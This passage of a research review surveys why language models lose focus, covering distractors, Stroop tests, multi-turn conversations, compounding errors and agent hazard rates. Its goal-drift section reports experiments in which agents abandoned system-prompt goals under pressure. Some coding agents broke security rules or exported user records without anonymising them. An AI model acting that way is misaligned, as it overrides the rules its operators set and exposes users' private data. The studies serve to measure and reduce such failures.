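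In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. They lost focus, but distance from the question doesn't explain it, because the question comes last. The models seem to have assumed that a complicated prompt must have a complicated answer. Another result fits this. When the researchers worded the trivial question to resemble a famous paradox, OpenAI's o3 did *better* with more distractors, perhaps because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

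Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either gave each model a budget, or set no budget, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The results depended on the method. With no budget, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest. This drop did not appear when the researchers set the budget. On logic puzzles, o3-mini improved with a larger budget, but its longer answers were worse when no budget was set. A model may write a long answer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the length did not cause the error. Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit question is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because it appeared with both methods.

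*Lost in the Noise*, a follow-up from January 2026, used only the sorting method. Without distractors, longer answers were worse on two tests and better on two others. When the prompt included closely related but unhelpful material, longer answers were worse on every test and for every model. The distractors also made the models write more. This result has the same weakness, since distractors may both confuse a model and lengthen its answer.

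Wu and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3. They controlled the length by limiting the number of reasoning tokens, and they put one useless sentence on the same topic just before the final question.

| Model and task | Reasoning limit | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, with irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | none | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | 4,096 tokens | 31.7% | 25.0% |
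| Qwen3-14B, competition maths | none | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, competition maths | 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, competition maths | none | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, competition maths | 4,096 tokens | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.6, logic questions | none | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| GLM-4.6, logic questions | 4,096 tokens | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The irrelevant sentence lowered every model's accuracy by more points when the model reasoned. But the models' accuracy without the sentence was also higher when they reasoned, and even with the sentence present, each did better with reasoning than without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6, both from autumn 2025, the drop was less than two points larger with reasoning. The clearest sign of harm was in Qwen3-14B on the logic questions. With the sentence present, raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens lowered its accuracy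 from 79.6% to 73.3%.

Gema and colleagues found no decline with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information in its questions. So some 2025 models do get distracted during long reasoning, but this depends heavily on the task and seems mild in the better models.

### Naming colours in a long list

Psychologists have used the Stroop task since the 1930s to test whether people can keep following an instruction that conflicts with a strong habit. A person sees the word "blue" printed in red and has to say "red". People answer more slowly because reading is so automatic, but they can keep answering correctly through long lists.

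Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models, which had to name the colour of each word in a picture with up to 40 words. The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026. When words and colours conflicted, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40.

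The control conditions make this the strongest behavioural evidence for loss of task focus. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that accuracy stayed excellent in long lists where words and colours matched. A model could get those lists right by reading the words, but Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models were also nearly perfect with strings of Xs, which contain no words. The models could therefore see the colours and get through a long list. They failed when the list was long and the instruction also went against the habit of reading the words.

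The result doesn't establish that the instruction faded while the model was writing. If it did, the first few colours should be right in a list of any length. The journal's figures for GPT-4o fit this well. They work out at about 4.6 correct colours in a list of 5, 5.7 in a list of 10 and 6 in a list of 40, as if the model named five or six colours and then began reading the words instead. But Dolan gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 1% with both 20 and 40 words, which would mean it read almost every word from the start. Claude's figures also count against gradual fading. It named about 10 colours correctly in a list of 40, although it had coped with lists of 20, so it must have gone wrong earlier in the longer list. Accuracy at each position would help to settle the matter, but a model that has read one word may also continue because its own text now looks like a list of words.

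A written word can interfere with naming its colour even when it isn't part of a long list. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on one coloured word at a time, and their accuracy in naming the colour ranged from 24% to 97%. One model scored 60.0% when told only to answer with a colour word, but 31.1% when told to ignore the written word. Mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it, much as the added requirements did in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

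Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so leading models still had this weakness in the second half of 2025. Models that write and run a program to identify the colours usually get them all right. Patel regards that as avoiding the test, though he expects more training data would let models handle longer lists.

Larger models are less prone to the habit in text. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models a written version of the task, their accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' drop was about 32 points larger than people's, but for models with at least 27 billion parameters it was only about 9 points larger.

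## Do agents and chatbots abandon the goal they were given?

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as software for trading shares or editing code. Its instructions are usually in a system prompt, which the developer puts at the start of the context. Goal drift happens when, over many steps, an agent moves away from the objective in its instructions.

An agent may drift because its original goal has lost influence over what it does. If so, drift should grow with the length of the text, whatever the goal is. The agent may instead weigh the original goal against a new one and choose the new one. Drift should then depend on how attractive the new goal is, and the agent should still be able to state the original. An agent may also simply continue the pattern of its own earlier actions recorded in the text.

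### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent checked prices and bought or sold shares. Emails from stakeholders and news articles contained arguments for the other goal, but none directly told the agent to switch goals.

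The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable stocks than it did when nobody applied pressure. If the proportion falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. After 30 steps, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal", with an order to ignore the other goal, removed nearly all the drift. The reminder was at the top of the context, as far from the late decisions as the goal itself, so it did not work by being closer to them. The more emphatic instruction may have attracted more attention, but a simpler explanation is that a fund manager has reason to listen to the fund's stakeholders unless told not to.

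Two other observations suggest that the agents weigh their original goal against competing ones rather than forget it. With profit as the goal and the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. If the agents were forgetting, the more capable models should have drifted less. While designing the messages, the researchers also noticed that an appeal to help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand.

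### Rules that agents break in one direction

An agent's likelihood of forgetting a rule shouldn't depend on the rule's content. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* by giving coding agents either a rule or its opposite. In one pair, the system prompt told the agent either to skip a repeated security check for speed or always to run it. The agent then worked through 12 programming tasks in random order, while comments in the code argued against its rule.

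GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. When a second model checked only for deliberate violations, it found the same rise from 0% to 100%. GPT-5 mini rarely broke the security rule when the comments argued for speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to export user records without anonymising them, but kept to the opposite instruction, to anonymise them. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted from the instruction to anonymise, and told the user that it was exporting the data without anonymisation.

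This is strong evidence of weighing, at least for rules about security and privacy. The reason violations increased over time is less clear. Each task added another comment against the rule, which gave the agent both more text to attend to and more arguments to consider. Some violations looked like lost focus. Without hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok still increasingly failed to follow a rule about writing test passwords into the code, and the second model did not judge those failures deliberate.

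### Length or precedent?

In a harder version of the trading simulation, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, recognise when it had reached a target, and then return to cutting emissions. The prompt used the emphatic wording throughout. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and more so after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, it was slightly slow to sell the old shares, but its record stayed nearly perfect past 100,000 tokens.

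Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift came from the length of the first phase or its content. They replaced the phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for every model, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old shares. Distance from the system prompt therefore explains little of the drift, which also limits how much attention dilution can explain.

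Arike and colleagues next kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these nonsense examples, and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted most before. They conclude that agents copy patterns from their context, but call this test only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Another problem is that an agent that copies nonsense can't make trades, which the score counts as maximum drift. The test shows that agents can copy nonsense from their context, but not that they adopt a goal implied by coherent past actions.

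At the end of the simulation, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. GPT-4o mini may have lost the original goal or inferred its goal from its earlier actions.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

In March 2026, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The models were given the goal of making a profit, and stakeholders pressed them to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, all the newer models showed little or no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before.

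The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted from its goal and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure in their own runs, generally drifted further after taking over. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

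Some of this inherited drift may reflect the shares the agent took over. The study's score counts existing holdings, so an agent that takes over a fund full of the wrong shares has to sell them to reach zero. After a change of goal, many models put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they left that detail out, GPT-5 mini also failed to recover fully, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. An unclear prompt doesn't explain why Qwen and Gemini kept moving towards the wrong goal, though the direct-pressure takeover used only one GPT-4o mini history.

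In another test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, although the system prompt now contained only the new goal. Claude with reasoning enabled and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal.

Agents may drift partly because they give too much weight to user messages. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user. Menon and colleagues tested whether models do this by putting a user message with the opposite goal straight after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini obeyed the system prompt every time, and Qwen did so the next most often. But Qwen had been among the models most prone to inherit drift, while Gemini, which had done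 better in several tests, mostly obeyed the user.

Following the right instruction and resisting a misleading history therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. The history showed an agent acting on the wrong goal but contained no new instruction from the developer. Length also can't explain the result, because the same models had kept to the goal when they took 30 steps themselves. Most likely, an agent treats past actions as a precedent, even when it can state the goal they violate.

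How far agents stray from their goal depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while administrators urged them to prioritise the sickest. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen recovered well. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models' views on treating patients by insurance status could also matter.

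### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift from the goal levelled off in conversations of eight to ten turns. It would have kept growing if each departure had made the next one more likely. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of each of three open models and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on the goal. The divergence is zero when two distributions match and increases as they differ.

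They modelled the change in this gap from one turn to the next as *a* + *b* × gap. For example, if *a* is 10 and *b* is −0.5, a gap of 16 grows by 2 and a gap of 24 shrinks by 2, so the gap settles at 20. They estimated that the gap for Llama-3.1-8B settles at 20.4, or at 17.6 when they restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7.

The reminder results are useful evidence that restating a goal can help, but the evidence for levelling off is less convincing. Two different models choose different words even when both follow the goal, so much of the gap may not be drift. An unusually high value also tends to be followed by a lower one just by chance, which makes *b* negative even if the gap is slowly growing, and ten turns are too few to rule out slow growth.

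### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A chatbot can also seem to lose its goal when the user explains it gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only says in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

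The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summaries. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was spread over several messages than when it was given whole. When the user sent all the reworded pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Length is also an unlikely cause, because most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even when the instruction was split across just two messages.

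The team ran every conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency. They measured a model's best-case ability by its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Best-case ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best-case score fell from 83 to 71, but its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

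Part of this contrast comes from how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, each answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves such a problem in six out of ten runs scores 100 for both best-case ability and unreliability. A moderate drop in the chance of success on every run can therefore raise unreliability without lowering best-case ability. Still, the models could often solve the problem in this format, but did so much less dependably.

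### An early guess that sticks

Laban and colleagues think that models answer before they have enough information, then rely too much on that answer. Suppose a model is told Jay's rate and target but not about the melting, and it answers three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the right answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The model may get this wrong if it adjusts its old answer instead of starting over. The error would have begun as a guess about a missing detail, though it would look like a failure to keep track of the conversation.

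The timing of the first answer fits this explanation. In maths and programming, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But the simulation stops as soon as an answer is correct. If the researchers measured timing against the actual length of each conversation, a successful first attempt would always count as late, which would exaggerate the benefit of waiting. The length of the programs is better evidence. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, as if the models had kept parts of earlier attempts.

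The researchers also tested whether repeating the instruction would help:

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then every piece again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final restatement of the earlier pieces recovered only about half of the loss, even though the user also told the model that its previous answers were wrong. If the models had only forgotten those pieces, the restatement should have recovered all of it. Something else in the conversation must explain the rest, and the model's own replies are the obvious candidate.

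The models also showed some sign of losing focus. When the user supplied documents over eight turns for a summary, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Translation did not get worse when the text came in pieces. A model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones, so a wrong start does less damage.

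### Removing the model's own replies

Later studies tested the explanation by removing the model's earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that this partly restored accuracy on the split maths problems. They also found that in real conversations, 14% of GPT-5.2's responses wrongly carried over material from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code that used a different method, and the model kept a setting from the old one.

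When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, every carry-over they retested disappeared. They conclude that the replies' content causes the problem, not their length. That is plausible, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a false claim from a reply that has been removed. The test also doesn't show that the new responses were correct.

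Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured correctness in newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for the three others, so the problem persisted in 2026. The researchers then replayed the conversations with every earlier reply changed to "Acknowledged". This raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss.

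The average change was small, but some kinds of task showed large changes in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to call software functions but lowered them by 0.133 in programming, probably because some earlier code was useful. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these would have changed on any rerun, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than rerunning the last answer with the history unchanged. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time, the effect had almost no link to how close the reply was to the end. A bad assumption could explain this result because it could do damage wherever it occurred, but gradual forgetting of the conversation would not obviously do so.

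Sticking to a guess therefore explains some of the loss, especially when the model has to commit to an action, but probably not all of it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the loss to the simulated user, which doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real user might object at once if the model assumed that no snowballs melted. Adding a mediator that rewrites the user's messages to make the intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance.

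Performance also drops on factual questions, where there is less of an answer to build on. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found that answer quality fell by 17% when the question came in pieces. Looking up documents improved the answers but did not close the gap.

Training can reduce the problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, 2026) trained models to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the whole conversation. These models did better on split problems, including harder maths than they had trained on. Even when given the full history, they outperformed models that normally used it, so the improvement did not depend on a shorter context. The training seems to have taught them to update their view of the problem as each new piece arrived.

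## Do early errors cause later ones?

A model that guesses too soon can do worse for the rest of a conversation, and some agents drift from their goal after taking over from an agent that drifted. Both results suggest that one error can lead to more. To test this, we first need to know how errors would add up if they were independent.

Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance of finishing without an error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. For 400 steps it is only 2%, even though the model makes just four errors on average.

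The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that models writing one token at a time are doomed in long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most tokens are nearly free of error and only a few decide whether the answer is right. If 20 of the 400 steps carry the 1% risk and the rest are safe, the chance of success is 82%. The formula also leaves out correction. A model that repairs half of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.5%, which raises its chance of success over 400 steps from 2% to 13%.

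The formula also assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The chance of a flawless run depends only on the hazard at each step, which is the probability of an error there when none has occurred before. Later errors don't affect that chance, because the run has already failed, so researchers have to score each step separately to find out whether errors cause more errors.

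### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each worth a number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to add the values of those words to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. Each message names the words to look up and the dictionary is in the context, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. Any errors must come from carrying out the procedure.

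The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. A single mistake therefore didn't make every later answer count as an error.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The models had almost no trouble when they only looked up words or only added two numbers.

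The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

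Larger models were more accurate over long tasks. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. This fits the proposed explanation, because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

Thinking before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3's thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. If this separation from earlier turns protected them, earlier errors may affect them more in tasks where they have to build on earlier results.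 Prompting the Gemma3 models to write a chain of thought, however, did not prevent self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues also tried three other remedies:

- **Self-checking.** They told models to recheck the previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled its context window and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
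- **Majority voting.** Gemma3-12B answered several times per turn, and the most common answer counted. The gain was small, even when the votes used as many tokens as a chain of thought.
- **A shorter history.** Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a great deal. This removes old errors but also shortens the text, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. It also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

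Thinking also let models take many more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 500 for Gemini. At such low rates, a model's context rarely contains an early error.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning affects agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it is still missing the same fact.

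Sometimes a model repeats an earlier error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the context of seven open models. When the models answered wrongly, they chose a wrong answer from the context more than 75% of the time. With one wrong answer in the context and three wrong options to choose from, the rate expected by chance is about a third. The wrong answers put into the context were random, so the models' existing tendency to choose particular wrong answers doesn't fully explain the repetition.

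Small agents also tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates two possible reasons. The agent may misunderstand the error message, or it may be copying text from its context. A clearer message should help with misunderstanding but won't stop copying, so in that case the software has to remove the failed call or prevent the agent from writing it again.

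### Editing letters in a DNA sequence

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on long answers that have only one correct version. In one task, the model has to swap A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. The rule is trivial, but the models got only 37.8% of the letters right on average.

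Across the tasks, answers with more early errors also had more later ones. When 15% of an answer so far was wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This doesn't show that the early errors caused the later ones, because a weak model or a hard problem will produce errors throughout, even if none of them affects another. The scoring also strengthens the correlation, because it compares each item with the correct one in the same position. If a model skips one letter of DNA, most of the following letters will be marked wrong even if it translates them perfectly.

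The researchers therefore edited the models' answers. They kept the prompt, changed some letters before a chosen position, and had the model write the next letter again. They compared the result with what the model did at that position after its original text. The model's ability and the difficulty of the sequence were the same in both cases, so only the edit could explain a systematic difference. DNA suits this test because each letter's partner depends on that letter alone. Editing one letter leaves the right answer for the others unchanged, whereas editing a running total would change every total that should follow.

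Adding errors to the text made the models less likely to get the next letter right. Correcting errors had the opposite effect, but a smaller one. The share of errors in the whole preceding text had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. This suggests that the models weren't just losing their place in the sequence, because then the most recent letters should have mattered most.

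Answer length had a separate effect. Among texts with the same share of correct letters, Amit and colleagues estimated that the probability of a correct next letter fell by about 0.43 as the answer grew, with nearly all of the drop in the first 67 letters. They correctly describe the effect as bounded, but it is also large. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the edits, because they adjusted for length statistically rather than varying it in an experiment.

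A model may also respond differently to inserted errors than to its own. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that even changing the style of a model's reasoning can make it harder for the model to recover. This matters less for DNA letters and running totals, where the edited text has the same format as the original. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to fix artificial errors were much worse at fixing their own. Even when a model noticed its error, it often repeated the wrong answer.

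### The accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave five leading models of 2025 repetitive tasks, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet or adding two long numbers. An answer counted only if all of it was right. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short answers, then fell sharply around a certain length, a drop the researchers call the accuracy cliff. Accuracy fell to half at lengths from 7 to 344 symbols, depending on the model and task.

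A constant error rate didn't fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. The researchers instead used this formula for the chance that an answer of length *N* is entirely right:

exp(−*βN* × *α*^(*N*−1))

Here *β* (beta) is the error rate for a single step, and *α* (alpha) is the factor by which the rate grows with each added step. If *α* is 1, the rate is constant. The table compares invented values, *β* = 0.001 and *α* = 1.02, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

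| Length of answer | Entirely right, constant error rate | Entirely right, growing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 88% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% |
| 150 | 34% | 6% |
| 200 | 24% | under 0.1% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their data do not show this, because they counted only flawless answers, and the number of those depends only on the hazard, the chance that a step fails when every earlier step was correct. If errors tended to occur together, there would be more flawless answers for the same average error rate. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. Both succeed 81% of the time if the failures are independent, but 90% of the time if they always happen together. The cliff shows that first errors become more likely in longer answers, and an earlier error in the answer cannot be the cause of a first error. The cause could still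 be an error in hidden reasoning, which the test did not score.

The researchers say that the mechanism remains open. Their formula isn't special either, since another curve fitted better in 14 of the 19 cases.

Splitting a task into parts can help a model handle longer tasks. On a task that involved multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to half rose from about 80 to 136 when it worked in two parts, and to 155 in three. If the error rate were constant, splitting would not help, because the model would still have to get every step right. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less under strict scoring, because it often made errors when it put the parts back together.

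### A theoretical limit

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a lower bound on the chance that a text of *L* tokens fails:

failure probability ≥ 1 − *γ*(*L*) × e^(−*εL*)

The rate *ε* (epsilon) is the lowest probability, at any step, that the next token alone makes an acceptable text unacceptable. The factor *γ* (gamma) is at most 1 and shrinks as smaller errors accumulate, a process Majumdar calls drift. With *ε* at 1% and no drift, the bound for 400 tokens is 98%, the same as in the simple formula, and drift can only raise the bound.

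The proof assumes that later text never undoes an error and that every step carries some minimum risk of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes both assumptions, since models often revise earlier text and most tokens carry almost no risk. The theorem therefore describes what happens if errors can't be repaired, but it doesn't show whether they can.

Majumdar also argues that drift does less damage in code, where most tokens depend on their neighbours, than in poetry, where a word may depend on the whole poem. This is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it. Under the theorem, *γ* falls no faster than exponentially for code and at least exponentially for poetry, so it could fall at the same exponential rate in both.

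A final result shows that a perfect checker would slow the damage by removing errors before the model builds on them. The self-checks in the running-total experiment were far from perfect. An external checker could do better when the items don't depend on each other. In the list of scientists, for instance, software could look up each birth year before the model writes the next entry.

### Do agents have a half-life?

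METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measured how agents' success rates fell on tasks that take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that the results fit well with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent's half-life is one hour, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. A constant hazard also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

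Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks of that length.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted curves with a parameter *k*, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The fitted value was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. This would mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

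However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 20%. Overall success falls by 10.5% over the first step but by only 3% between steps 10 and 11, even though the risk per step stays constant within each task. The drop shrinks because, by step 10, about 90% of the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

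Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If the fitted *k* is below 1, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Running each task several times helps, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the corresponding steps of a short one.

Zhao tested that condition with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result and the next number from each of two lists. The open model Qwen3-8B did the same 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones. The gap was twice as large for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

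Earlier errors in the answer can't explain why models make more mistakes at the same steps when the chain is longer. In a repeat of the experiment, Zhao looked only at Qwen3-8B runs that were correct up to step 18. The model made an error in the next six steps in 1.8% of these runs when the chain ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the effect of chain length in Qwen3-8B, and about half in gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the second half of the chain as a new task, its error rate fell to about that of a short chain.

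Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. The hazard seemed to rise for five leading models in METR's older data, but that conclusion depends on the same condition that failed in the arithmetic experiment. We therefore can't tell from task-length curves whether agents' early errors lead to later ones.

### Examining the first error

If early errors do harm, one remedy is to let the decoder go back and change them. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) developed a method that revisits a window of recent tokens and can replace some of them. They report that after further training with this method, a model with 8 billion parameters scored about 10% higher, in relative terms, on reasoning and coding tests. Because the window has a fixed size, the method suits errors that the next few tokens reveal,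 but it may not reach a birth year that the model invented several entries earlier.

Another approach is to find the point where a solution went wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions to competition maths problems by Qwen3-4B, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each point 16 times. In the examples the paper shows, the model often succeeded from the early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low. Whatever ruined those solutions probably happened near the drop.

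When an early error causes later ones, guessing can be mistaken for loss of focus. In the list of scientists, one bad guess at item 9 could lead to a run of bad entries. Those entries would be consequences of the guess, not separate evidence that the model lost track of the instruction.

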